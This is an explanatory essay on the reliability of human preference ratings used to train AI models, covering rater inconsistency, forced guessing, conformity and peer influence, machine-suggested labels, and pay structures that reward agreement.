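Weighting by confidence assumes that the rater has a view. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argue that raters often have none. They borrow two ideas from behavioural science. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no real opinion but wants to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. A constructed preference is a judgment formed on the spot from whatever stands out, so a change of wording can change it. In a classic demonstration, people chose A over B but assigned B the higher value when they had to value each separately.

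Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings by the same person in PRISM and PluriHarms. They used a language model to turn texts into lists of numbers and compared them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical texts. They matched two items rated by the same person if the similarity was at least 0.9 in PRISM, which contains exact repeats, or at least 0.7 in PluriHarms, which does not. They counted a matched pair as inconsistent if its ratings differed by at least 15 points on the 100-point scale. They found inconsistencies in 136 of 683 PRISM pairs (19.9%) and 240 of 673 PluriHarms pairs (35.7%). The median rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of their pairs in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms.

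These rates probably overstate how often raters contradicted themselves. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, only 65 had both the same prompt and the same response, and a rater may reasonably score two different responses differently. The paper's appendix also reports 43,933 PRISM pairs at the same threshold, 54.9% of them inconsistent, without explaining why this count is so much larger. PRISM raters often saw several models' answers to one prompt, so matching pairs by prompt alone would count ordinary preferences between those answers as inconsistencies.

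The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts. The researchers judged one prompt more harmful than the other in four of those pairs, so the three they considered equivalent are better evidence. In those three, 16.7% of ratings differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

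For a stricter test, the researchers kept the 44 PRISM cases in which one person had scored the same response from the same model to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 (57%) as non-attitudes. One rater saw "Hello" answered with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100. Another 14 cases (32%) were constructed preferences. For example, a rater gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model, which a rater could see as balanced or evasive. Four (9%) were measurement artifacts, in which the rater seemed to have misread the task. In one, the model repeated the user's question and received scores of 47 and 1. The researchers classified the last case (2%) as a real but unsettled preference.

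Forty-four cases is a small sample, and because the researchers selected them for inconsistency, the percentages do not describe PRISM ratings in general. The classification was also partly circular, because one criterion was whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, so greetings were almost certain to count as non-attitudes. A simpler explanation for the greeting scores might be that PRISM raters scored responses alongside others. A plain greeting may deserve a low score next to a warmer one and a high score next to a broken one.

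The paper claims that filtering out inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. For this test, the researchers grouped prompts by theme, such as child harm or privacy, rather than using the matched pairs. They measured how widely each rater's scores varied within a theme compared with random sets of that rater's scores. They then repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and compared verdicts from the whole pool with those from the half with the lowest variation, using 50 as the line between harmless and harmful.

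According to the appendix, 17 verdicts changed with the low-variation half and 11 with the high-variation half. The paper does not give the number of prompts on which the 18.6% is based. Out of all 150, 17 is 11.3%, and the two counts together are 18.7%. High variation may also reflect careful rating. Li and colleagues wrote their prompts to range from harmless to clearly harmful, so a rater who distinguishes carefully within a theme may vary more than one who marks the whole theme as dangerous. The low-variation raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes ratings more permissive, but the reason may instead be that stricter raters draw fewer distinctions.

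The researchers also consider the objection that the raters were simply inattentive. They reply that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, and that they vary with wording and content. Carelessness is therefore unlikely to explain all of them, but scores alone cannot show whether the person who rated the greeting had no opinion or wasn't looking. Another objection is that a richer noise model could account for the inconsistencies, for instance by giving each rater and each item its own error rate. The researchers agree that such models exist, and that someone who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference worth training on. But they argue that different causes need different treatment, since a label that reflects a non-attitude should be discarded, while a misread task means the instructions need fixing. This is a good argument for finding the cause during a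 rating programme, but a weaker one about training, because they acknowledge that nobody has tested whether filtering or weighting by these checks improves a reward model.

Asking raters for written reasons does not reliably reveal when they have no real preference. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose between pairs of AI responses and explain some of their choices. On four of each person's 20 trials, the explanation page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants did not object to 91% of these 200 swaps. One person had chosen an answer that linked Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. When shown the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, the person praised it as specific and accurate.

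Wu counted a swap as detected only if the person mentioned it, so anyone who noticed but said nothing counted as fooled. Twenty of the 50 people showed some awareness, nine of them only in a questionnaire afterwards. The original choices may also have been sensible, since people can forget a good decision about an unfamiliar text. Even so, a rater's fluent justification of a choice is poor evidence that they actually prefer it.

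### Repeated and reworded items

Repeating some of a rater's earlier items can reveal drift and also tests for unstable answers. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with a minimum of 15 to 20 repeats per rater. They recommend placing at least 20 other items before each repeat, and preferably showing it in a different session. In their example, 10,000 ratings at $0.50 each cost $5,000, and repeating 5% of them adds $250. On a 100-point scale, they treat a gap of up to 15 points as consistent and one of more than 30 as inconsistent, while for pairwise choices they treat any reversal as inconsistent.

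Twenty repeats give only a rough estimate of a rater's consistency. If a rater repeats their choice on 16 out of 20, the standard error is about nine percentage points. This is precise enough to spot someone who answers almost at random, and so agrees with themselves about half the time, but not to rank good raters. When a comparison is repeated, the responses should also swap positions, because a rater who always clicks on the left looks perfectly consistent if the order stays the same but reverses every choice if it changes.

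Reworded items test whether a rater responds to an item's meaning or its phrasing. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest writing second versions of 10–15% of items and showing each version to different raters, which needs no extra ratings. A few raters can later judge both versions. Both versions must measure the same thing. "How dangerous is this prompt?" is a fair rewording of a question about harm, but "Is this response accurate and complete?" adds a second criterion to "Is this response accurate?".

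A rater who is inconsistent on many items may need retraining, but if many raters are inconsistent on the same item, the problem is probably the item. Neither check detects a consistent misunderstanding, so the nine raters who take "complete" to mean "long" would pass both.

### The option to abstain

Some unstable answers come from raters who would have preferred not to answer. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend offering an "unsure" or "cannot judge" option, not penalizing raters for using it, and counting how often they choose it on each item. In December 2024 Google reportedly restricted skipping for people who rated Gemini's answers. Its contractor GlobalLogic had let them skip a prompt if they lacked "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)". According to Engadget, which relayed a TechCrunch report on internal guidance, the new rule was "You should not skip prompts that require specialized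 domain knowledge." Raters were to judge the parts they understood and note that they lacked knowledge of the subject. They could still skip a prompt if much of the information was missing or if the content was harmful and required special consent forms. One contractor objected that the point of skipping was to pass the task to someone better qualified.

Google replied that raters also judge style and format, and that the new wording would not necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy because raters assess only what they understand. It also pointed to FACTS Grounding, a new benchmark that tests whether answers are accurate and sufficiently detailed. The reply is reasonable if the form has separate fields for format and accuracy, or if someone uses the notes to exclude uninformed accuracy ratings. A rater who knows no cardiology can still see that a table is broken, but if the form asks for one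 overall score, their guess about the cardiology will affect it.

Requiring raters to guess can make a majority vote much less accurate. Suppose three specialists are each right 90% of the time about which of two medical answers is better, and err independently. Their majority is right 97% of the time. If six more raters have to answer and guess at random, the majority of all nine is right only 82% of the time. People who cannot check an answer may also all rely on the same cues, such as fluency or a confident tone. If those cues lead all six to choose the wrong answer, the majority is wrong even when all three specialists are right.

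Raters may skip questions to avoid slow work, and those who stay to answer a hard question may be the most overconfident rather than the most expert. Even so, *Multi-object Classification via Crowdsourcing with a Reject Option* (2016) shows mathematically that more skipping can improve a crowd's accuracy under certain conditions, because the number of questions a worker skips helps determine how much weight that worker's other answers get. *Double or Nothing* (2014) reports nine experiments with payment schemes that let workers skip questions or state their confidence. Workers made far fewer errors on the questions they attempted than under ordinary payment, for a similar total cost. Some of the improvement would have come from leaving out the hardest questions, and in a rating programme someone still has to answer those. A skip button therefore works best when it sends the item to a better-qualified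 rater and records the reason, so that the developer can tell missing expertise from a badly written question.

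## How peers and confident colleagues change a rating

Averaging ratings works best when each rater has judged the item alone. In practice, raters ask questions in chat rooms, discuss examples at calibration meetings and sometimes see an earlier score on the screen. Some talk through disputed items, as GlobalLogic's raters did in consensus meetings. A label given after these exchanges may be better than the rater's first impression, or it may repeat a colleague's mistake.

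Almost all the evidence on this question comes from other tasks. Participants judged lines, faint patterns, general-knowledge questions, inkblots or conference papers, and none rated a chatbot's responses. In the closest experiment, crowdworkers labelled human conversations while seeing a language model's suggestions. The effects probably run in the same direction when people rate chatbot responses, since choosing between two long answers leaves more room for doubt than comparing two lines, but their size may differ.

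### Two reasons to follow others

The psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard (1955) distinguished two kinds of influence. Informational influence means changing an answer because other people's answers seem to be evidence. Normative influence means changing it to avoid standing out. *A normative theory of luck* uses the same distinction to explain why a popular choice can be a bad one. Some people follow the crowd because they think it knows more, and others because they feel uncomfortable going against it.

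A rater who prefers response A may switch to B after learning that three colleagues chose B. The rater may suspect an overlooked error in A, look again and find a wrong date, or may still think A is better but choose B to avoid an argument. The label is the same in both cases. Anonymity reduces the social pressure to agree, but it doesn't help when a rater sincerely believes that the colleagues know best. Hiding the colleagues' answers until the rater has committed to one addresses both problems.

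Deutsch and Gerard used a line-judging task to test the distinction between conforming to gain others' approval and conforming because others may be right. People who answered anonymously from separate booths followed a wrong majority less often than people who sat together, though they still sometimes did. People were much more independent when they wrote down their own answer before learning the others'. Offering a prize to the most accurate groups made people conform more.

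### A unanimous majority

Deutsch and Gerard had borrowed the task from Solomon Asch, whose experiments of the 1950s are still the best-known demonstration of conformity. Each participant sat with six to eight people who secretly worked for Asch, and everyone said aloud which of three lines matched a reference line. The participant answered second to last. On trials where all the others gave the same wrong answer, the 123 participants erred 36.8% of the time.

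Two variations help explain why. When participants wrote their answers privately while the others still spoke aloud, errors fell by about two-thirds. The majority's answers were just as informative as before, so most of the original effect was probably normative. When one other person in the room gave correct answers, errors fell to about a quarter of the usual rate. That person provided both evidence and social support, so this result fits either explanation. It suggests that one visible dissenter in a rating team could make others more willing to report what they see.

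Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment in Switzerland with five confederates and 210 participants, most of them students. On the six trials where the confederates were wrong, one group of participants gave wrong answers 33% of the time. A second group, which earned one Swiss franc for each correct answer, did so 25% of the time. Participants then answered five political questions, for which the researchers varied the confederates' answers. When the confederates said that trade unions should have more power, 72% of participants agreed, compared with 29% when the confederates said the opposite. The average difference over the five questions was 38 percentage points. Judging tone or helpfulness is more like answering these questions than like judging the length of lines, because measurement can't settle the answer.

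Paying for accuracy may not help on hard items. Franzen and Mader describe an earlier experiment in which 90 people identified men they had briefly seen, alongside two confederates who gave the same wrong answers. The chance of a $20 reward cut conformity by about half, to 15%, on the easy task but increased it on the hard one. The sample was small, but the pattern makes sense because someone who wants to be right and can't tell which answer is correct will take the group's answer as the best available evidence.

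Screening for raters who resist pressure may be hard. Franzen and Mader measured intelligence, self-esteem, need for approval and five broad personality traits, and only openness was convincingly related to conformity. Who makes up the majority may matter more. In a Bosnian replication listed in *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity*, students conformed more when the majority belonged to their own group. Raters who share a supervisor and a chat room are, in an obvious sense, members of the same group.

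Accounts of Asch's work often leave out how much people resisted the group. *Manufacturing Pessimism* points out that about 68% of the answers on critical trials were independent, although roughly three-quarters of participants conformed at least once. On those trials, Asch had the group give the wrong answer. Real colleagues are usually right more often than chance, so a rater who follows them will sometimes correct a mistake. Whether following them does harm depends on how it affects the raters' combined judgment, which Asch did not measure.

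### Seeing other people's answers

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, measured social influence in a setting with almost no social pressure. In groups of 12, 144 students sat in separate cubicles and estimated six facts about Switzerland, such as the number of murders registered in 2006. They answered each question five times, and between answers they saw either nothing, the group's average, or everyone's estimates. The students earned money only for being close to the truth, so they had no financial reason to agree with anyone.

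Those who saw other answers moved closer together, while the group's combined estimate did not become significantly more accurate. Lorenz and colleagues explain this with an identity that holds for any set of scores $x_i$ with mean $\bar{x}$ and right answer $t$:

$$(\bar{x}-t)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-t)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar{x})^2$$

The squared error of the average equals the average squared error of the individuals minus the spread (variance) of their scores. If the right score for a response is 6 and three raters give 3, 5 and 7, the average is 5. The individual squared errors average 3.67, the spread is 2.67, and the squared error of the average is 1. If the raters then see one another's scores and all settle on 5, the individual squared errors average 1, the spread is 0, and the squared error of the average is still 1. Each rater looks at least as accurate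 as before, but the average is no more accurate. The developer also loses the disagreement that signaled uncertainty, and the scores no longer span a range that includes the right answer.

Lorenz and colleagues measured how far a range had to extend from the middle of the 12 estimates, in both directions, to include the truth. After students saw others' answers, the range had to extend about one more estimate on each side. These students also became more confident in their estimates than students who saw no answers, even though nobody saw anyone else's confidence.

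People often got the order of magnitude wrong on these questions, so the researchers measured the group's accuracy with a geometric mean, which limits the effect of huge guesses. The students saw the arithmetic mean, which was usually far too high. The convergence may be weaker with scores from one to seven, because nobody can be wrong by a factor of ten. The effect was also milder for easier questions. Still, the experiment shows that raters' answers can lose independence even when they fear nobody. Paying each rater for individual accuracy may make this worse. *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* reports more conformity when people earned money for their own accuracy than when the group shared the reward. Moving towards the average is a good way to reduce one's own error, but it harms the group's decisions.

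A single visible vote can influence later ones. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, randomly gave some new comments on a news website an immediate up-vote or down-vote. The experiment covered about 101,000 comments over five months. A planted up-vote made the next reader 32% more likely to vote the comment up and raised its final score by 25% on average. Planted down-votes had no lasting effect because other readers tended to correct them. If raters behave similarly, an inflated first score will be harder to correct than an unfairly low one. However, the votes were public and unpaid, and readers chose which comments to vote on, whereas paid raters have to judge whatever they are assigned.

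Even strangers' written comments can be persuasive. In *An experimental study of the influence of anonymous information*, Szymanski, Cross and colleagues (2025) asked 242 Americans to choose the best of four descriptions for each of ten inkblots, on two occasions. On the second occasion, some people first read five anonymous comments in favour of one description. The comments multiplied the odds of choosing that description by about 2.4 when it was already the most popular and by about 4.3 when it was the second most popular. In the second case, the top two swapped places for seven of the ten inkblots. People who had been confident in their first choice were less likely to switch. Inkblots have no right description, so these changes were not errors, but a developer studying people's preferences would have recorded a different winner for those seven inkblots.

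The closest parallel to expert rating is scientific peer review. In *Does My Rebuttal Matter?*, Gao, Eger and colleagues (2019) studied reviews for a large 2018 conference on language technology. About three reviewers scored each paper independently, then read the authors' reply and one another's reviews and could change their scores. Reviewers kept their original overall score in 87% of the 3,870 reviews, raised it in 245 and lowered it in 248. The average stayed at 3.17 out of 6. A reviewer's final score depended mainly on the initial score and its distance from the other reviewers' scores, and the authors' reply had little additional effect.

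Gao and colleagues interpret this as conformity, but the study was observational, and reviewers saw their colleagues' arguments along with the scores. The data can't distinguish a reviewer who lowered a score after reading about a flaw in the statistics from one who disliked being the outlier. A log of raters' revised labels would have the same problem.

### The pull of a confident colleague

Moussaïd, Kämmer and colleagues (2013), in *Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation*, studied how one person's answer influences another's. In their main experiment, 59 people answered 15 general-knowledge questions and rated their confidence from 1 to 6. They then saw the answer and confidence of one randomly chosen person and could revise. In 53% of the 885 cases they kept their own answer, in 43% they moved part of the way toward the other answer, and in 4% they adopted it.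 Most people kept their answer when they were more confident than the other person. The other answer had the most influence when it was moderately different and came from someone at least as confident.

Confidence tracked accuracy poorly, so this was an unreliable way to use advice. Before people saw anyone else's answer, those who gave the maximum confidence of 6 had a good or very good answer 80% of the time, but at a confidence of 5, 39% of answers were bad or very bad. Across all answers, there was no significant correlation between confidence and error. After the exchange, even high confidence became a worse guide, because people grew more confident when they saw an answer similar to their own.

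Moussaïd and colleagues turned their findings into rules for 52 simulated people and ran 300 rounds of paired exchanges. Most of the simulated people ended up with similar answers, sometimes around a cluster of unsure people who happened to agree, and sometimes around one or a few who were very sure. When a confident minority competed with an unsure cluster, the minority prevailed once it made up roughly 15% of the group, which would be three people in a team of 20 raters. That figure comes from a simulation that assumes people keep reacting in the same way after hundreds of exchanges. The simulated groups moved away from the truth about as readily as towards it.

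The confidence heuristic is the habit of treating a speaker's confidence as a sign that the speaker is right. Paul Price and Eric Stone (2004) asked people to compare two imaginary financial advisers who gave the probability that various stocks would rise. People tended to prefer the adviser who made more extreme forecasts, even though that adviser was overconfident and the more moderate one was better calibrated. The same habit may affect how raters judge a model's responses, since an assertive answer sounds informed.

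People can correct for a speaker's confidence when they see that speaker get something wrong. In mock-trial experiments, Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues (2007) found that people initially believed a witness who was sure of everything more than one who admitted doubt about some details. After both turned out to be wrong about a detail, the witness who had been sure of it lost credibility, and the one who had expressed doubt about it became the more believable of the two.

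Raters rarely learn whether a confident colleague was right, because most preference labels are never checked. A colleague who is always certain and often wrong can therefore keep a good reputation for months. A programme could reveal the problem by reporting how often each rater's confident answers on gold items were correct.

Even then, people may give the wrong weight to each other's opinions. Mahmoodi, Bang and colleagues (2015), in *Equality bias impairs collective decision-making across cultures*, studied pairs of people in Denmark, Iran and China who made joint decisions. Partners gave each other's opinions nearly equal weight even when one was better at the task, so the better partner listened too much and the weaker one too little. They continued to do so when the researchers told them about the gap in ability or offered them money for joint accuracy. Tenney's participants may have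 found it easier to adjust because they were judging two strangers, while Mahmoodi's also had to judge themselves.

*Making better decisions in groups* notes that partners also tend to match each other's level of confidence. This further hides any difference in ability. The review suggests that treating everyone as equal may help people avoid conflict or share responsibility for a hard decision. Both motives are likely among raters who have to keep working together.

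### When two raters do better than one

Mahmoodi's experiment built on a study of when pairs gain from talking. In *Optimally interacting minds*, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) had two people view faint patterns and decide which of two displays contained the stronger one. Each person first answered privately. If they disagreed, they discussed it and gave a joint answer. Pairs did better than their better member did alone when both were about equally good at the task, but worse when their abilities were very unequal.

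A simple model accounts for both results. Let a person's sensitivity $s$ be how clearly they perceive a difference, relative to the noise in their own perception. For a difference of size $d$, their evidence, measured in units of that noise, averages $sd$ and has a variance of 1. Partners who tell each other how sure they feel, and choose the side with the greater total, are adding these two quantities. The sum averages $(s_1+s_2)d$ and has a variance of 2. Dividing by its standard deviation gives the sensitivity of the pair:

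$$s_{\text{pair}} = \frac{s_1+s_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

*Haptic communication optimises joint decisions and affords implicit confidence sharing* rewrites this rule in terms of the stronger partner. The pair beats the stronger partner only if $(1 + s_{\min}/s_{\max})/\sqrt{2} > 1$, so the weaker partner needs more than $\sqrt{2}-1$, or about 41%, of the stronger partner's sensitivity. The table shows what this means if the stronger partner is right 84% of the time and the noise follows a bell curve.

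| Weaker partner's sensitivity, relative to the stronger | Weaker partner's accuracy | Pair's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 84% | 92% |
| 70% | 76% | 89% |
| 41% | 66% | 84% |
| 20% | 58% | 80% |

The weaker partner in the last row still does better than guessing, at 58%, so an ideal pair would use both partners' evidence. If they could communicate their evidence and its reliability separately, their joint sensitivity would be $\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}$, which is never below the better partner's. According to *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition*, unequal pairs fell well short of that ideal and performed about as the simpler rule predicts. This is probably because "I'm fairly sure" combines how strong the evidence looks with how good the speaker's eyes are, and the listener can't separate them.

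The rule comes from research on perception, and nobody appears to have tested it on people who compare chatbot answers. If it holds for them, pairing a physician with a generalist to judge a medical answer could produce worse labels than the physician would alone, while pairing two physicians of similar ability should help.

People can get some of the gain without talking to each other. *Does interaction matter?* describes an experiment where people judged patterns alone and stated their confidence. A computer then paired people of similar reliability, adjusted their confidence to a common scale and, on each trial, took the more confident person's answer. These virtual pairs outperformed their better members. The method fails when the more confident person tends to be wrong. *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* cites studies in which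 pairs kept relying on misleading confidence and did worse together than alone. A rater and a colleague may both be very sure that a fluent falsehood is true.

### What one copied answer does to a majority

Three raters answer a question with two options, each of which is correct half the time. Each rater is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

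$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.784$$

Two of these raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 58\%$ of the time.

Suppose one of the three raters starts copying a confident colleague who, like everyone else, is right 70% of the time. The two now always vote together, so they decide every majority, and the majority's accuracy falls from 78.4% to 70%. Mean agreement between pairs rises from 58% to 72%, because the copier and the colleague always agree while the other two pairs still agree 58% of the time. A manager who monitors only agreement will think the team has improved. Even if the rater copies on only one item in three, the majority's accuracy falls to 75.6% and mean agreement rises to about 63%.

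Keeping only unanimous labels, a common way to clean a dataset, does not correct for copying. With independent raters, 37% of items get unanimous labels, and 93% of those labels are right. When one rater copies another, 58% of items get unanimous labels, but only 84% of those are right. The developer keeps more labels that look reliable, but their error rate is more than twice as high.

Copying a much better colleague can improve the result. If the colleague is right with probability $q$ and the other two raters are each right 70% of the time, an independent majority is right with probability $0.49 + 0.42q$. If those two copy the colleague instead, the majority is right with probability $q$, which is higher only when $q$ is above about 84%.

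The damage is greater when the confident colleague has a consistent bias. For example, ten raters might compare pairs of responses in which the shorter one is better. Nine raters choose the shorter response 70% of the time, and the tenth always picks the longer one. As a result, 63% of the labels favour the shorter response, and a Bradley-Terry reward model learns a score gap of about 0.53 in its favour. If four of the nine start copying the tenth, the share falls to 35%, and the model learns a gap of about 0.62 in favour of the longer response.

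A standard formula measures how much information remains. If $n$ raters have errors of equal variance and each pair of errors has a correlation of $r$, averaging their ratings is as good as averaging

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

independent ratings. With a correlation of zero, ten raters are worth ten. With a correlation of 0.1 they are worth about 5.3, and with 0.3 about 2.7. However many raters a developer adds, the effective number never exceeds $1/r$, so at a correlation of 0.1 even a thousand raters are worth fewer than ten independent ones.

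The earlier example of a half-point error shared by all raters follows the same pattern. If the shared error varies from item to item with a variance of 0.25, and each rater's personal error has a variance of 1, the correlation between two raters' errors is 0.25/1.25, or 0.2. Nine such raters are worth about 3.5 independent ones. In the copying example, the average correlation over the three pairs is one-third, so the effective number is 1.8. The formula applies when ratings are averaged, because the third rater still affects the result, but under a majority vote the three raters are worth exactly one.

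Agreement on gold items can help detect correlated errors. Two raters who are each right 70% of the time should agree on 58% of two-way items if their errors are independent, and on $58 + 42r$ percent if their errors have a correlation of $r$. Agreement of 72% therefore implies a correlation of one-third. Copying can produce such a correlation, but so can variation in item difficulty. If 40% of the items are so easy that everyone gets them right, and everyone guesses on the rest, accuracy is also 70%, and two raters who have never met will agree 70% of the time. A better test for copying compares agreement before and after raters could see one another's answers, on items of the same difficulty.

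### When exchange improves accuracy

In other experiments, people did better after seeing each other's answers. In *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*, groups of six estimated proportions in pictures over three rounds, and the median individual error fell from 11.9 to 10.0 and then to 9.8 on a scale of 0 to 100. Jayles, Sire and Kurvers (2021), in *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence*, also found that estimates improved, by a similar amount whether people saw all the other estimates or only an average.

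These results contradict Lorenz less directly than they seem to. Individual errors fall whenever people move towards an average that is more accurate than most of their individual ratings, as with the three raters who all settled on 5. This helps a developer who uses one label per item, but a developer who averages several labels benefits only if the average itself moves closer to the truth.

For *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds* (2017), Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola had more than 1,300 people make estimates online and revise them after seeing the answers of a few others. In networks where everyone had the same number of connections, the group average became more accurate. People who started closer to the truth tended to revise less, so the average moved towards their answers. When everyone saw the answer of one person at the centre of the network,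 the group average moved towards that answer and became more or less accurate depending on where it lay. A lead rater whose opinion everyone reads in a chat room is in a similar position to that central person.

In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) draw on theory, simulations and four earlier datasets with 2,885 people. They conclude that the effect of a central figure depends on how the first estimates are distributed, as well as on the shape of the network. If most people start with the same bias, exchange can strengthen it. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* explains that people move towards the most common answers, so a biased group ends up clustered even more tightly around the wrong value. It suggests making use of the people who resist influence. That would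 fit Becker's finding that accurate people revise less, but in a rating team resistance may also come from overconfidence.

In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds* (2018), Joaquin Navajas and colleagues asked a live audience of 5,180 people general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People first answered alone, then discussed some of the questions in groups of five and tried to agree on an answer. The average of the groups' answers was substantially more accurate than the average of the original individual answers. Averaging only four group answers, from 20 people, was also more accurate than averaging the whole crowd's individual answers.

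This design differs from copying in two ways. People could explain how they had reached an estimate, so a good argument could outweigh a confident guess. The groups also had no contact with each other, so a mistake that spread through one group did not reach the others. If the same 20 people had held one conversation, they would have produced only one answer, with no others to average it with. Discussion may be especially useful for numerical estimates, where it can expose absurd guesses that would distort an average. A choice between two responses has no such extremes, and nobody appears to have run the experiment on preference labels. A programme trying structured discussion can keep the raters' private first answers and compare these and the answers given after discussion with gold items.

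### A model's suggestion as a colleague

Raters increasingly see a machine-suggested label before they give their own, because checking a label seems quicker than producing one. If every rater sees the same suggestion, their errors can become correlated even though they never meet.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested how AI suggestions affect annotation in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, with 410 crowdworkers who produced more than 7,000 annotations. The main task used 200 quotations from community conversations in New York about health and vaccination. Workers marked which of 20 themes each quotation contained, and the researchers accepted a theme if at least three of five workers chose it. One group worked unaided. The others saw themes suggested by GPT-4, shown as a plain list, as a list labelled as AI-generated, or already highlighted on the form.

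In the unaided group, the majority chose 40% of the themes that GPT-4 suggested. Among workers who had seen the suggestions, the majority chose 81% to 87%, depending on the format. Telling workers that the list came from AI therefore did little to protect them from its influence. All five workers chose 38% of the suggested themes when the form had already highlighted them, compared with 8% without suggestions. Workers with suggestions also felt more confident but were no faster, although they had to answer an extra question about the quality of each set of suggestions.

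The researchers then graded GPT-4 against the workers' labels using an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model adds wrong themes or misses correct ones. The same model scored 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions in a plain list. Unaided workers found the theme "Basing decisions on data" in 4 quotations, while workers who had seen GPT-4's list found it in 19.

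Workers moved towards whichever list of suggestions they saw. When the researchers used suggestions from another model, Meta's Llama 3.1, its score against the assisted labels also rose, from 0.44 to 0.79. The two models agreed with each other only moderately, with an F1 score of 0.62, so their lists could not both have been right. The suggestions may still have made the labels better, and the study has no independent right answers that could rule this out. Twenty themes are a lot to keep in mind, and a list may remind workers of some they would have overlooked. Workers rated the suggestions as somewhat to very helpful, and those who saw them failed simple comprehension checks no more often than the unaided group.

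A suggestion that is more accurate than any individual rater can still make the majority vote less accurate. Suppose five raters are each right 70% of the time on a two-way choice, and their independent majority is right 84% of the time. They then see an AI verdict that is right 80% of the time, and each rater adopts it on a random half of the items. Individual accuracy rises to 75% and agreement between raters rises from 58% to about 70%, but the majority is right only 83% of the time because several raters can adopt the same wrong verdict. If the verdict is right 90% of the time, the majority improves to 90%, which is no more accurate than the verdict alone.

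Schroeder's crowdworkers judged conversations between people, and specialists might defer less. The models were older and weaker than those that now propose labels. Raters have more reason to agree with a better model, which makes its remaining errors harder to catch. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that showing the model's confidence or several alternatives might weaken the effect, but they tested neither.

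If raters record an answer before they see the model's suggestion, the developer keeps an independent label and the raters can still correct an oversight. A developer can also measure how much the suggestion sways raters by hiding it on a random sample of items. If raters agree with the model on 60% of 400 items when the suggestion is hidden and on 70% of 400 similar items when it is shown, the difference is about three standard errors, which is too large to put down to chance.

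## What disagreeing costs a rater

Hiding colleagues' answers protects a rater's judgment only until someone checks it. A rater whose answer then looks wrong can lose the fee for the task, access to more work, or the job. Raters who know this may give the answer they expect the checker to want. This pressure is a form of normative influence, but it works through pay and job security, so it also affects people who work alone at home.

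### When pay follows agreement

Most preference labels have no known right answer, so one option is to pay raters for agreeing with one another. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, traces this method, called output agreement, to a 2004 computer game in which two players saw the same image and scored if they typed the same label. Lehmann points out that players do best by guessing the popular answer. Someone who recognises an Iberian lynx should type "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species.

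Suppose a programme pays $1 for a safety label if it matches a randomly chosen peer's label. A rater thinks a response is unsafe but expects 70% of peers to call it safe. An honest "unsafe" earns 30 cents on average and a false "safe" earns 70 cents, so honesty costs the rater 40 cents. The cost is higher if the label has to match the majority of a panel. If nine peers each independently have a 70% chance of saying "safe", the majority says "safe" about 90% of the time, and an honest "unsafe" earns about 10 cents on average.

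Under either rule, raters do best by answering honestly only if they expect most of their peers to agree with them. If everyone reasons this way, the 30% who privately think the response is unsafe also say "safe". Agreement between pairs of raters rises from 58% to 100%, and the developer never learns that the raters disagreed about the response.

Access to work can matter more to a rater than the fee. *Effort-aware Fairness* (2025) recruited people on Prolific, a platform for paid research participants, and accepted only those with an approval rate of at least 99%. Someone with two rejections in 100 submissions could not take part. This filter keeps out careless workers, but if clients reject answers for being unusual, it also gives careful workers a reason to avoid unusual answers.

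*The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) reports that GlobalLogic expected its content moderators to maintain 97% accuracy. If accuracy means agreement with a reviewer who is wrong on 5% of items, a moderator who makes no mistakes scores 95% and misses the target. A rater who makes no mistakes can fail a test for the same reason if some of its gold answers are wrong.

Contesting a decision takes time, often unpaid. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* reports that many remote workers who train language models receive no pay for meetings and discussions. A rater who earns 50 cents an item and completes 40 items an hour gives up $5 to spend 15 minutes contesting a 50-cent rejection. Tight time limits also make disagreeing harder, because agreeing with the expected answer needs no explanation. In SlashGear's *AI Can Be A Dangerous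 Tool*, a former rater writes that the time limits were too short for careful work. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* reports similar complaints from people who reviewed Bard, Google's earlier chatbot, for as little as $14 an hour.

*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) argues that unmonitored raters will drift towards answering at random to save effort, even if they start with good intentions. A programme therefore has to check raters' effort without punishing them for disagreeing.

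### Who settles a doubt

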